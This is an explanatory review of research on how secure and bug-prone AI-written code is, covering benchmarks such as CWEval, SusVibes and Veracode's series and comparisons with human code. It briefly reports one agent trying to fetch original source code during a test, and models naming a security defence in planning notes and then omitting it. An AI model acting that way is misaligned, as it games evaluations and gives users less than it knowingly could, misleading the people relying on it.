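Copilot now offers very different models, so these results describe only its past behavior. No study appears to have repeated Asare's count of vulnerabilities, fixes and other code with a current assistant. *SecureVibeBench* (2025) comes closest in design. It traces C and C++ vulnerabilities back to the change that introduced them and gives the same task at that point to coding agents, which are AI systems that explore a project, edit files and run code on their own. *SecRepoBench* (2025) has 318 tasks in which a model or agent fills a gap in a real C or C++ project. The benchmark then runs an input that crashes the program if the original vulnerability is back. This test catches the same flaw however the code is written, but it doesn't count verbatim copies.

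Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, tested agents on whole features instead of single lines. They collected 186 features from open-source Python projects, choosing ones that a programmer had first written with a vulnerability. They removed each feature and had agents rewrite it from a description that didn't mention security. Claude 4 Sonnet, using the SWE-agent framework, produced working code for 57.0% of the tasks, but 79% of those working solutions failed the security tests, as the programmers' first versions had. On Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, the most secure system in April 2026 scored 84.9% for working code and 24.0% for security.

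Comparing Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro gives a rough test of capability. In SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro solved twice as many tasks (37.1% against 18.3%), but about 65% of each model's working solutions were vulnerable. In the other two frameworks, the vulnerable share was higher for Gemini 3 Pro (79% against 59%, and 81% against 71%). The extra tasks it solved may have been harder to solve securely, but it was also secure less often on the tasks that all four models in the study solved (21.4% against 30.4%). That comparison covers at most 37 tasks in any framework, so the difference is uncertain.

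Nearby code still affected agents' security in 2026. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, removed the code around 20 known memory flaws in C and C++ projects and had agents write it again. They made two copies of each project, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere was secure. On average, the five agents, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, avoided the flaw 35 percentage points less often in the insecure copy. GPT-5.6 Sol dropped the most, from 91% to 42%. The effect may be smaller in most code, because the researchers chose places where the project had closely similar code elsewhere.

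A second experiment suggests that the agents were copying particular patterns, not inferring that the author was careless. Three of the agents wrote web applications in a folder that already contained others. The existing applications made the new code less secure if they had weaknesses that could also occur in it. Weaknesses that didn't apply to the new application had no consistent effect, whereas a model that inferred carelessness should have written worse code in both cases. The agents' explanations of the memory flaws also suggest copying. When Sun and colleagues asked three of the agents why they had written the vulnerable code that way, the agents cited similarly vulnerable code in the project at least 75% of the time.

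Memorization may also play a part, since the C and C++ projects are public. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to fetch the original source code in half of its attempts and failed only because the test had no network access. GLM 5.3, an open model, mentioned remembering the code in 64% of its reasoning traces, but Sun and colleagues couldn't tell which version it remembered.

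## Security flaws across model generations, 2023 to 2026

Comparing versions of Copilot can't show whether better models write safer code, because too much else changes along with the model. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models directly on the same tasks. Newer models wrote secure code more often, but none did so reliably.

The researchers chose three successive flagship models from each of seven companies, released between February 2024 and July 2026, along with smaller or cheaper versions where these existed. Google and OpenAI keep their models' parameters private, while DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba (which makes Qwen) publish theirs.

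The tasks come from *CWEval* (2025), a set of 119 short exercises in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. The model gets the start of a function, a comment describing what the function should do, and the libraries it may use. Every task involves something risky, such as writing a user's text to a log, but the comment doesn't mention security. Each model wrote 100 answers per task, and all but two models ran at a temperature of 0.8. One set of tests checked whether the function did what the comment described, and another ran it on an input designed to trigger the weakness.

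The main measure is the functionality-security gap, which is the share of all programs that work but fail the security test. If 90 of 100 programs work and 60 of those also pass the security test, the gap is 30 percentage points.

### Why the gap can mislead

Suppose a model's programs work with probability f, and a working program is secure with probability s. The secure-and-working rate is then f × s, and the gap is f × (1 − s). A large rise in f can increase both of them, whichever way s moves. In this invented example, each model writes 1,000 programs:

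| | Older model | Newer model A | Newer model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working and secure | 300 | 450 | 630 |
| Working but insecure | 200 | 450 | 270 |
| Not working | 500 | 100 | 100 |
| Secure-and-working rate | 30% | 45% | 63% |
| Insecure share of working programs | 40% | 50% | 30% |
| Functionality-security gap | 20 points | 45 points | 27 points |

Model A writes more programs that both work and are secure than the older model does, but its working programs are also more likely to be insecure. This makes model A the riskier choice for a developer who accepts whatever passes the functional tests. Model B is better than the older model on both measures, but it also has a wider gap between how many programs work and how many are also secure, because more of its programs work.

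Model A's pattern also occurs in practice. On Endor Labs' leaderboard, switching GPT-5.5 from OpenAI's Codex tool to the code editor Cursor raised the share of tasks with working code from 62.6% to 84.9%, but raised the security score only from 22.4% to 24.0%. If code has to work to count as secure, as in the tests by Zhao and colleagues, 64% of the working code was insecure with Codex and 72% with Cursor.

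### Seven families, three releases each

In all seven families, the newest flagship had a higher secure-and-working rate than the first. The table shows how much the gap changed, in percentage points, from each family's first flagship to its newest. Negative numbers mean a narrower gap, and an asterisk marks changes that were not statistically significant.

| Family | Middle flagship, one attempt | Newest flagship, one attempt | Newest flagship, 50 attempts |
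|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 Sol | −20.5 | −17.5 | −14.8 |
| DeepSeek, V3 to V4 Pro | −1.1* | −9.4 | −16.0 |
| MiniMax, M2.1 to M3 | +1.0* | −5.6 | −8.5 |
| Qwen, 3 to 3.5 | +0.5* | −5.0 | −3.3* |
| Z.ai, GLM 4.5 to GLM 5.2 | −1.4* | −4.6 | −7.7 |
| Moonshot, Kimi K2 to K2.7 | +0.5* | −3.7 | not significant |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro | −6.5 | −2.7* | −10.7 |

With one attempt, about 44% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's working programs were insecure, compared with 30% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Google seems to have made the least progress when measured by the gap between the share of programs that work and the share that both work and are secure, which fell only from about 31 points to 28. The drop is small mostly because the share of working programs rose from 69% to 94%.

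The insecure share of working programs must have fallen in the other families too, because the gap narrowed and the secure-and-working rate rose in every family. The insecure share equals the gap divided by the sum of the gap and the secure-and-working rate. OpenAI's gap fell from 30 points to 13 while the share of its programs that worked rose, so the insecure share fell by more than half.

Almost all of OpenAI's improvement came with GPT-5 in August 2025, and the gap for GPT-5.6 Sol, released eleven months later, is about 3 points wider. The table compares releases, which cover different lengths of time. OpenAI's three flagships span 26 months and MiniMax's less than six, so a small change at MiniMax may still be fast. Moonshot's improvement is the least certain because it was significant only with one attempt (p = 0.015), and with seven families tested, one such result could be due to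 chance.

The column for 50 attempts shows whether a model can solve a task securely at all. If b of the 100 answers to a task are secure and work, the chance that a random 50 of the 100 include at least one such answer is 1 − C(100−b, 50)/C(100, 50), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With b = 3, the chance is 88%, so a model can do well on this measure even if it rarely writes the secure version. With 50 attempts, the middle flagships of Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot had a wider gap than their predecessors, but with one attempt they did not. They seem to have lost the ability to solve a few tasks securely while doing about as well as before on a typical try.

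More parameters can't fully explain the progress, because DeepSeek V3.2 is the same size as V3, yet its gap with 50 attempts was 11.4 points narrower. Reasoning before answering can't fully explain it either, since the study ran all three DeepSeek flagships without it. The newer models may have been trained on CWEval, including its secure sample solutions, and Santos de Moura and colleagues acknowledge that this could inflate the improvement.

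An earlier study by Cannavale and colleagues tested GPT, Claude Sonnet and Meta's Llama on the same tasks and concluded that models were getting smarter but not safer. Its numbers for GPT are nearly the same, with the gap falling from 36 points to 14. Llama's gap did not change significantly, but the five other families with published parameters show that such models were not all stagnating. Stagnation had looked general because Llama was the only family with published parameters in the earlier study.

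### Smaller models

Santos de Moura and colleagues also compared flagships with their compact versions, testing 11 pairs of models with one attempt and with 50. The gap did not differ significantly in 13 of the 22 comparisons, and it was wider for the compact model in eight of the other nine.

They conclude from the results with 50 attempts that this penalty shrinks over time. In the first generation, the gap was wider for the compact model by 8.4 points at Google, 5.3 at OpenAI and 9.8 at Qwen. In the newest generation, only OpenAI's difference, 4.0 points, was significant. But with one attempt, which is closer to how people use these models, OpenAI's penalty grew from 0.4 points to 6.3.

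Gemini 3.7 Flash, Google's newest compact model, is the only compact model that did significantly better than its developer's flagship. It came out six months after that flagship, Gemini 3.1 Pro, so its lead may have more to do with its later release than with its size.

The best comparisons of size come from companies that publish parameter counts and released two sizes of a model at about the same time. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters and V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion. Their programs worked almost equally often, but the gap was 5.9 points wider for Flash, which suggests that size helped with security in particular. The Qwen 3.5 versions with 397 billion and 27 billion parameters showed no difference. But the larger one uses only 17 billion parameters for each token, fewer than the smaller one, so it is not clearly the bigger model in practice.

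### Veracode's series

Veracode, a company that sells tools for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, has tested models in the same way since July 2025. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes 80 tasks in which the model completes a function that can be written securely or insecurely. The tasks cover four languages and four types of flaw, with five tasks for each combination. The prompts don't ask for security. Veracode's own scanner checks the code without running it, so code that doesn't work still passes if the scanner finds no flaw.

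The first three columns below come from ITPro's *Researchers tested over 100 leading AI models on coding tasks*, Veracode's spring update and Vonk's *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (2026). The October results also come from Vonk. The numbers are pass rates in percent, and the fifth row is a simple average of the four above it.

| | July 2025 | Spring 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
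|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 85.6 | 86 | 87 | 87.4 |
| SQL injection | 80.4 | 82 | 83 | 83.7 |
| Cross-site scripting | 13.5 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Log injection | 12 | 13 | 12 | 12.6 |
| Average of the four | 47.9 | 49.0 | 49.3 | 50.4 |
| Published overall average | 55 | 55 | 56 | 62 |

In October, Veracode (2026) reported the first meaningful gain since the series began, a 6-point rise in the overall average over three months. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%. By type of flaw, only cross-site scripting moved noticeably, from 15% to 18%. Vonk points out that a 3-point rise in one of four equally weighted types adds less than 1 point to the average, so the published breakdown cannot account for the 6-point gain.

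Veracode's July report, *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), suggests a reason. Its overall average is 56%, but models specialised for code average 51% and general-purpose models 52%. No mix of 51% and 52% can produce 56%, so the breakdowns must cover different models from the overall average. They may include all of the more than 100 models Veracode has tracked, while the overall average covers only the current ones. Vonk found that the October headline average equals the average of the 18 models on the current leaderboard.

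If the breakdowns do pool old and new models, they hide most of any recent change. Suppose 100 older models pass 15% of the tasks on cross-site scripting, and adding 18 new ones raises the average to 18%. The new models would have to pass about 35%. The same calculation gives them gains of only 3 to 5 points on the other three flaw types, so cross-site scripting would account for most of the improvement. The pooling is a guess, though, and it doesn't explain why the spring averages by flaw type and by language differ, at 49% and 51.5%. They should be the same, because there are five tasks for each combination.

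The 6-point rise is also based on different sets of models, because Veracode tested 11 in July and 18 in October. Adding stronger models to the test could have raised the average even if no company's models had improved.

The best score rose only from 72% to 73% in a year, a difference of about one task in 80. The October 2026 announcement gives the previous high as 68%, GPT-5.5's score in July, but Veracode had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini and 70% for GPT-5 in October 2025. This fits the results on CWEval, where OpenAI's models also improved sharply with GPT-5 but not after it.

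Veracode found that model size had almost no effect. Large models averaged 53% in July 2026, and medium and small ones averaged 51%. By October, according to Vonk, the figures were 55% for large models and 51% for small ones. Reasoning had a slightly larger effect, with reasoning models averaging 56% and the others 51%.

Veracode sells protection against insecure code and recommends its own products in its press releases, so it has a commercial interest in these results. Its October announcement of progress serves that interest less well than its earlier reports of stagnation did, which makes the announcement somewhat more credible. Models also do poorly on log injection in the CWEval results, which come from university researchers.

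### Why log injection lags behind SQL injection

In a log injection attack, an attacker adds a false entry to a program's log by entering text that contains a line break. For example, if the program records failed logins by writing "Login failed:" and the username, the attacker can enter a username that continues on a new line with "Login succeeded: admin". In cross-site scripting, the attacker's text contains code that a web page then runs in another visitor's browser.

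Whether such a function is dangerous depends on where its text comes from. Writing a name to a log is harmless if the name comes from a fixed list, or if an earlier function has already removed the line breaks. The logging code is the same whether it is safe or dangerous, and the code that determines which may be in another file. Veracode argues that models are good at recognising familiar patterns but bad at following data through a program.

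A model can prevent SQL injection without knowing where the input came from, because a parameterised query keeps the user's text separate from the database command and works just as well when the text is harmless. Choosing a strong encryption method doesn't require knowing the source either. Escaping text for a web page (replacing the characters that browsers read as code) is less simple, because text that has already been escaped comes out garbled if it is escaped again.

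The CWEval results suggest that data flow is only part of the problem. Each task fits in one function that receives the unsafe text as an input, so there is no long path to follow. Yet almost all working programs from nearly every model failed the tests for log injection and HTTP response splitting. In response splitting, a line break in an attacker's text adds false headers to a web server's reply. Removing the line breaks takes one extra step, and current models can do it, since GPT-5 secured more than half of its working programs against response splitting.

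Having a secure option ready to use seems to matter more. Python and Go can escape text for a web page with a single call, but in C the model has to write its own function. Google's Flash models got the rate of cross-site scripting close to zero in Go and Python, while every working C program from Gemini 3.7 Flash was vulnerable, even though the data takes the same path in all three languages.

Libraries make a similar difference when a program checks a signed login token. Python's library requires the programmer to name the signing method before it reads the token, and only 4% of working Python programs were insecure. In Go, the models' programs often accepted any signing method from one group, and 73% of the working programs were insecure.

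Models also differ more widely on cross-site scripting than Veracode's average of 18% might suggest. On CWEval, none of the working programs from OpenAI's newest flagship were vulnerable to it, while Qwen's models of every generation failed almost every time. These rates depend on very few tasks, because CWEval often has only one or two per weakness.

More capable models sometimes introduce a flaw that their predecessors avoided. In one group of tasks, which involve searching a text for something the user enters, the older flagships used a plain text search. The newest ones from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek treated the user's entry as a regular expression, a pattern that can match many different strings. Regular expressions are more flexible, but an attacker who controls both the pattern and the text can choose a combination that takes an extremely long time to process.

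### Whole applications and real projects

*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) went beyond single functions and asked models to write a complete backend, the part of a web application that runs on the server. Its 392 tasks combine 28 applications with 14 programming frameworks. The researchers test whether each application works and then attack it, so they count a security failure only when an attack succeeds, not when a line of code merely looks suspicious. OpenAI's o1, the best model of early 2025, produced working applications for 62% of the tasks. On average, the attacks succeeded against about half of each model's working applications.

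*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) tested six models from 2026 on the same 150 scenarios at three scales, from a single function to a whole repository. All six models produced working code for 52 of the scenarios at every scale. GPT-5.6 Sol's code was insecure in 12 of these (23.1%) when it wrote a function and in 22 (42.3%) when it worked in a repository. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate stayed near 25%. Because the comparison includes only scenarios that every model solved at every scale, the rise can't come from GPT-5.6 Sol solving harder tasks that are also harder to secure.

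This suggests that the low rates on CWEval are optimistic for everyday work, as does a test from July 2026. Ilya Kabanov of the firm The Weather Report tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 200 tasks. Checkmarx, which sells security tools, paid for the study but says it did not design the tests or influence the conclusions. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the models produced working code 83% to 95% of the time, compared with 44% to 61% for an earlier generation.

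Accounts differ on what the study's second figure, 24% to 36%, measures. Lagonsin describes it as the share of all answers that both worked and were free of the flaw in question. On the page for Checkmarx's *The Weather Report*, it is the share of working code that was secure. The second reading fits better with another figure in both accounts, which is that roughly two thirds to three quarters of working answers were insecure. If that reading is right, between about 20% and 34% of all answers were both working and secure.

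Gemini 3.1 Pro was also in the CWEval study, where about 30% of its working programs were insecure. In Kabanov's test, the figure was at least 57% on either reading. The rate was higher partly because many of his tasks came from SusVibes, a benchmark by Zhao and colleagues that uses places in real projects where programmers are known to have made mistakes.

On SusVibes, Claude 4 Sonnet solved 11.8% of the tasks correctly and securely in 2025, and GPT-5.5 in Cursor solved 24.0% in April 2026. Most of the gain came from writing more code that works, since the insecure share of working code fell only from 79% to about 72%.

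Kabanov found that models wrote vulnerable code even though they could usually name the right defence when he asked. In several cases, a model described the defence in its planning notes and then wrote the vulnerable version anyway. In one test, the model with the highest rate of correct code had the lowest security score. Chen and colleagues' definition of misalignment would cover a model that can name the defence but leaves it out, at least where the user would have wanted the secure version.

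### What scanners miss and what they wrongly flag

The idea that better models write less secure code goes back at least to December 2023, when researchers at Meta published CyberSecEval. They tested models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and GPT families and found that the more capable ones tended to suggest insecure code more often. In August 2025, the vendor Sonar reported a similar result after scanning five models' answers to more than 4,400 Java tasks, as covered in SiliconANGLE's *Study finds newer LLMs introduce more severe coding bugs* (2025).

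Both studies judged the code with scanners, and CyberSecEval did not check whether the code worked. This can make a weak model look safe, because a function that does nothing, or breaks off before it reaches the database, contains no SQL injection. A more capable model writes the query and so has more opportunities to write it insecurely. CyberSecEval may have counted insecure suggestions correctly, but it didn't show that working code from better models was less secure.

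A scanner also misses flaws that match none of its rules. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite a test on code from Copilot in which CodeQL found the expected weakness in 18.46% of programs, while people who read the code found it in 73.84%. CyberSecEval's detector did better, catching 79% of the flaws that people had found. In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) ran CodeQL on Python code from seven AI tools. CodeQL found no instances of six of the twelve weaknesses they sought, and it had no rules for three of those six. They used GPT-4o to search for the six, so part of their result depends on another model's accuracy.

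Missed flaws distort a trend less if the scanner misses the same share every time, but that share may change. Suppose half the programs from both an older and a newer model are vulnerable. If the scanner catches 80% of the older model's vulnerable programs but only 60% of the newer model's, perhaps because the newer code is more elaborate, the measured rates are 40% and 30%. The newer model then looks safer even though it produces vulnerable programs just as often. Veracode didn't report how often its scanner is wrong in its spring or July update.

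Scanners can also flag safe code. Vonk gives an example from his own website, which inserts search results into the page using `innerHTML`, a classic cause of cross-site scripting that a simple rule would flag. But the search library is supposed to escape the text first, which would make the line harmless. To check this, a scanner would have to analyse the library as well. Like the model, it has to work out where the text came from and what has already been done to it.

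Running an attack avoids many of these errors because the attack either succeeds or fails. But CWEval tests each program only for the weakness its task targets, so a program that passes can still have other flaws. A test can also be too strict. For example, one fails a function that writes line breaks to a log, even though the logging library in a real project might remove them.

Tests on applications also need a rule for handling broken programs. For its BaxBench runs, *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports both the share of working applications that were secure and the share of all fully tested applications, working or not, that an attack broke into. The second figure is useful for comparing models of different capability because it doesn't depend on which applications worked.

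### Habits or copies?

These tests all measure the overall flaw rate for certain weaknesses only. A program fails if the attack succeeds, however the code is written. Most of the tasks have no faulty human-written line that the model could have repeated, so the results don't measure the verbatim bug rate or the bug/fix ratio.

These flaws could still reflect habits that models learned from people. Models from seven companies all left line breaks in log entries, mostly by writing the message into the log unchanged. Most programmers probably do the same, but there is no figure for how often they do, just as there is none for Pearce and colleagues' Copilot scenarios.

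Veracode blames the training data for the lack of progress, arguing that models learn what is common, whether or not it is correct. One of its examples is building SQL queries by joining pieces of text. This is an odd choice, because SQL injection is one of the two flaws that models usually avoid, with a pass rate above 80%. If old code on GitHub is full of such queries, models have largely stopped imitating them. Java is a more convincing example. Veracode suspects that models do badly in Java, where the pass rate was 31% in October, because so much public Java code is older than today's secure libraries.

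Some insecure choices came from the prompt. In one CWEval Python task that involves reading a YAML file, the prompt imports the YAML library's unsafe loader. About four in five working answers used that loader and were vulnerable, while the rest called the safe function and were secure. In JavaScript, where the loader is safe by default, no working answer was vulnerable.

Of these tests, the SusVibes tasks come closest to showing copying. Checkmarx describes one involving Starlette, a popular Python web framework. In 2023, Starlette's developers fixed a path traversal flaw, which let attackers read files outside the permitted folder. When an AI agent rebuilt the feature in 2026, it reintroduced the flaw. Across the study, 65% to 75% of the working solutions reintroduced a vulnerability that developers had already fixed.

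This still doesn't show that the agents remembered the old code, because two different functions can have the same flaw. An agent might have repeated the flaw because it had memorised Starlette's original code, or because it had seen neither version and left out the same check as the programmer. An agent that had memorised the repaired version could have avoided the flaw.

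## Whether models' mistakes resemble people's mistakes

A model inherits an error when it makes the error because its training data included people's faulty code, and would not have made it after training only on correct code. This is hard to test directly, so researchers have mostly asked how closely models' bugs resemble people's.

### Ten kinds of bug

Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2024) sorted 333 faulty Python functions written by CodeGen, Codex and Huawei's PanGu-Coder into ten bug patterns in *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code*. The tasks came from real projects. Each model received the first line of a function and the programmer's description, and the 333 functions are answers that failed the tests. Two researchers labelled every function independently, using as many labels as they needed. They agreed on 258 and settled the rest with a third researcher. The table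 gives percentages.

| Pattern | What the model did | CodeGen | PanGu-Coder | Codex | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation | Solved a different problem | 22.8 | 24.1 | 15.0 | 20.8 |
| Missing corner case | Overlooked an unusual input | 5.6 | 19.9 | 23.5 | 15.3 |
| Silly mistake | Wrote redundant or pointless code | 14.7 | 4.3 | 7.8 | 9.6 |
| Hallucinated object | Used something that doesn't exist | 5.1 | 14.9 | 10.5 | 9.6 |
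| Incomplete generation | Stopped early or wrote nothing | 13.7 | 3.6 | 9.8 | 9.6 |
| Wrong attribute | Used a property the object lacks | 7.6 | 9.9 | 8.5 | 8.6 |
| Non-prompted consideration | Added a step nobody asked for | 6.6 | 6.4 | 11.8 | 8.2 |
| Prompt-biased code | Solved only the example in the prompt | 8.1 | 3.6 | 7.2 | 6.5 |
| Syntax error | Broke the rules of Python | 9.1 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 6.1 |
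| Wrong input type | Passed the wrong kind of value | 6.6 | 8.5 | 2.6 | 5.9 |

The paper presents these figures as shares of the faulty functions, but they must be shares of the labels, because each column adds up to 100% even though 38% of the functions had several labels. Misinterpretation therefore affected about 31% of the functions, not 21%.

Among the bugs in models' code, Tambon and colleagues consider only misinterpretations and missed corner cases similar to people's bugs. In one task, Codex had to write code that checks whether an address refers to the local computer. The code recognised "localhost" and two numeric addresses but not the computer's own network name. A programmer the researchers surveyed admitted they would have forgotten one of those numeric addresses.

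The researchers think people rarely make most of the other mistakes. For example, Codex called a function, `find_path_to_glob`, that didn't exist, and CodeGen wrote an "if" statement with the same code in both branches. The two human-like patterns make up 28% of CodeGen's labels, 39% of Codex's and 44% of PanGu-Coder's. Codex was the strongest of the three models, so this share did not simply rise with capability.

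The study has no sample of human bugs. The researchers and 34 survey respondents judged what people do. The study also compares a model's first draft with a programmer's finished code. People may well call functions that don't exist, but their editor usually flags this before they save the code to a project.

Imitating people can also produce bugs that no person would leave in finished code. Programmers often call a helper function before writing it, or keep it in another file. Codex may have copied this pattern when it called helpers that it never defined.

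### The same functions, written by people and by models

*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compares model-written code with a human baseline of 787,562 Python, Java and C functions from about 34,000 public projects. For each function, three models wrote their own version from only its first line and description. The models were DeepSeek-Coder (33 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-Coder (32 billion) and an OpenAI model (GPT-3.5 for Python and Java, gpt-oss-20B for C). Scanners then checked the human and model versions for vulnerabilities and for defects, which here include poor practice such as unused variables. The table shows the percentage of functions with at least one finding.

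| | People | OpenAI | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects, Python | 55.5 | 38.7 | 61.0 | 62.5 |
| Defects, Java | 34.3 | 35.3 | 69.9 | 27.2 |
| Defects, C | 45.9 | 42.4 | 49.3 | 46.0 |
| Vulnerabilities, Python | 5.6 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 5.7 |
| Vulnerabilities, Java | 3.0 | 8.2 | 19.6 | 6.1 |
| Vulnerabilities, C | 8.9 | 9.4 | 9.1 | 6.7 |

The models' functions were on average only about half as long as people's, so total counts make the models look better than they were. In C, people's code had more security findings in total than any model's, but the average lengths imply about 8 findings per 1,000 lines for people, 11 for Qwen, 12 for gpt-oss and 25 for DeepSeek. The shorter functions probably also did less. Improta and colleagues suspect that the models left out error handling and unusual cases, but nobody ran the code to check.

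The types of defect differed too. In Python, nearly half of the findings in people's code were uses of names that start with an underscore, which by convention are internal to a class. Programmers often do this on purpose. The models' most common defect was an unused function parameter, which appeared 213,000 times in Qwen's code and 27,000 times in people's. In Java, people wrote overly complicated functions, while DeepSeek left in 38,000 print statements.

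Some of these differences come from the design of the study. The models had to start from the first line of a longer function written by a person, so whenever they left out a feature, its parameter went unused. They also couldn't see the rest of the project, so they had fewer internal names to misuse. People's functions may have grown complicated over years of changes.

The results also cast doubt on the idea that people rarely write identical branches. In C, a check for repeated branches produced about 22,000 findings in people's code, 14,000 in gpt-oss's and 13,000 in Qwen's, though the models had slightly more findings per line. The check also covers "switch" statements, where programmers may repeat a branch deliberately.

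The models' code more often let an attacker's input run as a system command. The scanner found this 13,419 times in GPT-3.5's Python and 2,243 times in people's. People's C code had more buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory (29,164, against 14,231 to 22,454 for the models). High-severity vulnerabilities were also more common in people's C code, whereas *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025), which covered only Python and Java, had concluded that they were more common in AI-generated code.

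The largest contrast was in Java, where the scanner found path traversal 14 times in people's code, 4 times in Qwen's, 2,886 times in GPT-3.5's and 3,738 times in DeepSeek's. Even so, the models may have learned this flaw from people. The human Java functions came from popular projects, whose programmers are probably more careful than most. The flaw could be more common in tutorials and student projects, which the models may also have trained on.

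### A newer model, and code from agents

The models in that comparison are old by now, but Improta and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, on 600 of the tasks. These are the percentages of functions with at least one finding:

| | Defects, people | Defects, Claude | Vulnerabilities, people | Vulnerabilities, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 62.0 | 63.0 | 15.5 | 28.0 |
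| Java | 57.5 | 64.5 | 12.5 | 16.0 |
| C | 72.0 | 68.5 | 40.0 | 46.5 |

Claude's defects resembled people's far more than the older models' did. Its code had 933 defects and people's had 947, with a similar mix of types, and its functions were nearly as long as people's in Python and Java. Its vulnerabilities were less similar. In Python, where the rates differed most clearly, the scanner found 26 cases of input running as a system command in Claude's code and 8 in people's.

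The choice of tasks probably exaggerates the difference in security. Improta and colleagues selected tasks on which at least two of the older models had produced several findings and shared a type of flaw, but they did not require the human versions to be faulty. If Claude struggles with the same tasks as older models, it will compare less favorably with people on these tasks than on ordinary ones.

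Memorisation could explain some of Claude's similarity to people. Improta and colleagues argue that a model that had memorised the original functions would look more like people, so memorisation can't have caused the differences they found in the main comparison. But that argument doesn't rule it out as a cause of the similarity, and they didn't test whether Claude remembered the functions.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) is the best comparison for code that people use. It compares 2,275 accepted pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from AI agents with 2,275 from people, all made to popular Python projects up to November 2025. The agents' changes were about as likely as people's to introduce bugs, or less likely, and most of the differences were not significant.

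This result shows how often the changes introduced bugs, but not whether the agents' bugs resembled people's. Reviewers had already rejected the proposals they considered worst, and agents mostly worked on repetitive, well-defined tasks. The human group may also include AI-written code, because Mazloomzadeh and colleagues counted a pull request as human if it showed no sign of an agent.

### Do logical errors increase, or only their share?

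Gao and colleagues conclude from their survey that stronger models make fewer low-level errors, while logical and semantic errors become more prominent. A semantic error is valid code that does something other than what the programmer meant. If so, the remaining bugs should look more like people's, because editors and compilers also catch most low-level errors before people finish their code. Models' mistakes could therefore become more like people's even if models copied no more bugs than before.

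The survey's evidence for this trend is weak, though. Gao and colleagues looked at which types of bug the published studies reported for each OpenAI model from GPT-2 to GPT-4o. A study that found one syntax error counts the same as one that found a thousand, so the survey doesn't measure how many bugs each model produced or what share of them each type made up. The result also depends on how many researchers studied each model and what they looked for, and Gao and colleagues advise caution.

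In Tambon and colleagues' sample, the proportions of different errors fit the trend. Syntax errors and silly mistakes make up 24% of the labels for CodeGen and 11% for Codex, while missed corner cases make up 6% for CodeGen and 24% for Codex. The researchers balanced the sample between the models, so these percentages can't show which model made more errors of any type.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a weaker model fails 600 of 1,000 tasks, 200 because of low-level errors and 400 because of logical ones. A stronger model fails 150, 15 because of low-level errors and 135 because of logical ones. The share of failures caused by logical errors has risen from 67% to 90%, but their number has fallen by about two thirds.

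According to Gao and colleagues' survey, Liu's team found fewer hallucinations in larger DeepSeek models, which ranged from 1.3 billion to 671 billion parameters. The largest model had the fewest, but a higher proportion of its hallucinations involved libraries or the surrounding project. Another study in the survey, by Wang's team, found fewer arithmetic errors in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 than in smaller models, but all six models tested struggled with complicated conditions. These results are evidence that stronger models make fewer low-level errors, but they don't show that stronger models make more errors in logic.

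As with the security scanners, a weak model can appear to make fewer errors of one type because its code fails in other ways. In a study by Zhong's team, GPT-4 misused programming interfaces most often and Llama 2 least often, but much of Llama 2's code didn't compile.

### The same mistake for different reasons

People also make the same mistakes without copying one another. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities independently write the same missile-defence program. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes these shared failures to ambiguous instructions, common design strategies and similar reasoning.

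*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. The researchers used 23 models to write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal, and 48 of the 69 versions passed a first set of 200 tests. They then ran these 48 on a million random inputs. Twenty-seven never failed, but two or more versions failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

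Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometric mistake. The program must check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle with a radius of 5 can contain them. Many of the shared faults in the 1986 programs also involved geometric calculations.

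In 81 of the 146 pairs of faulty programs written in different languages, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. A line of Pascal doesn't work unchanged in Rust, so the programs must have shared a faulty method rather than identical code. The models could still have learned that method from public code, and Ron and colleagues list shared training data as a possible influence.

Another shared error has a clearer cause in the task itself. The instructions didn't specify which of two ways to measure an angle, and the two can give different answers when the angle is very close to the limit. Gemini 3.1 Pro's versions used a different method from the reference program and failed on such inputs. Rewriting the instructions to remove the ambiguity would test this explanation, because an error caused by the ambiguity should then disappear, while a memorised one may remain.

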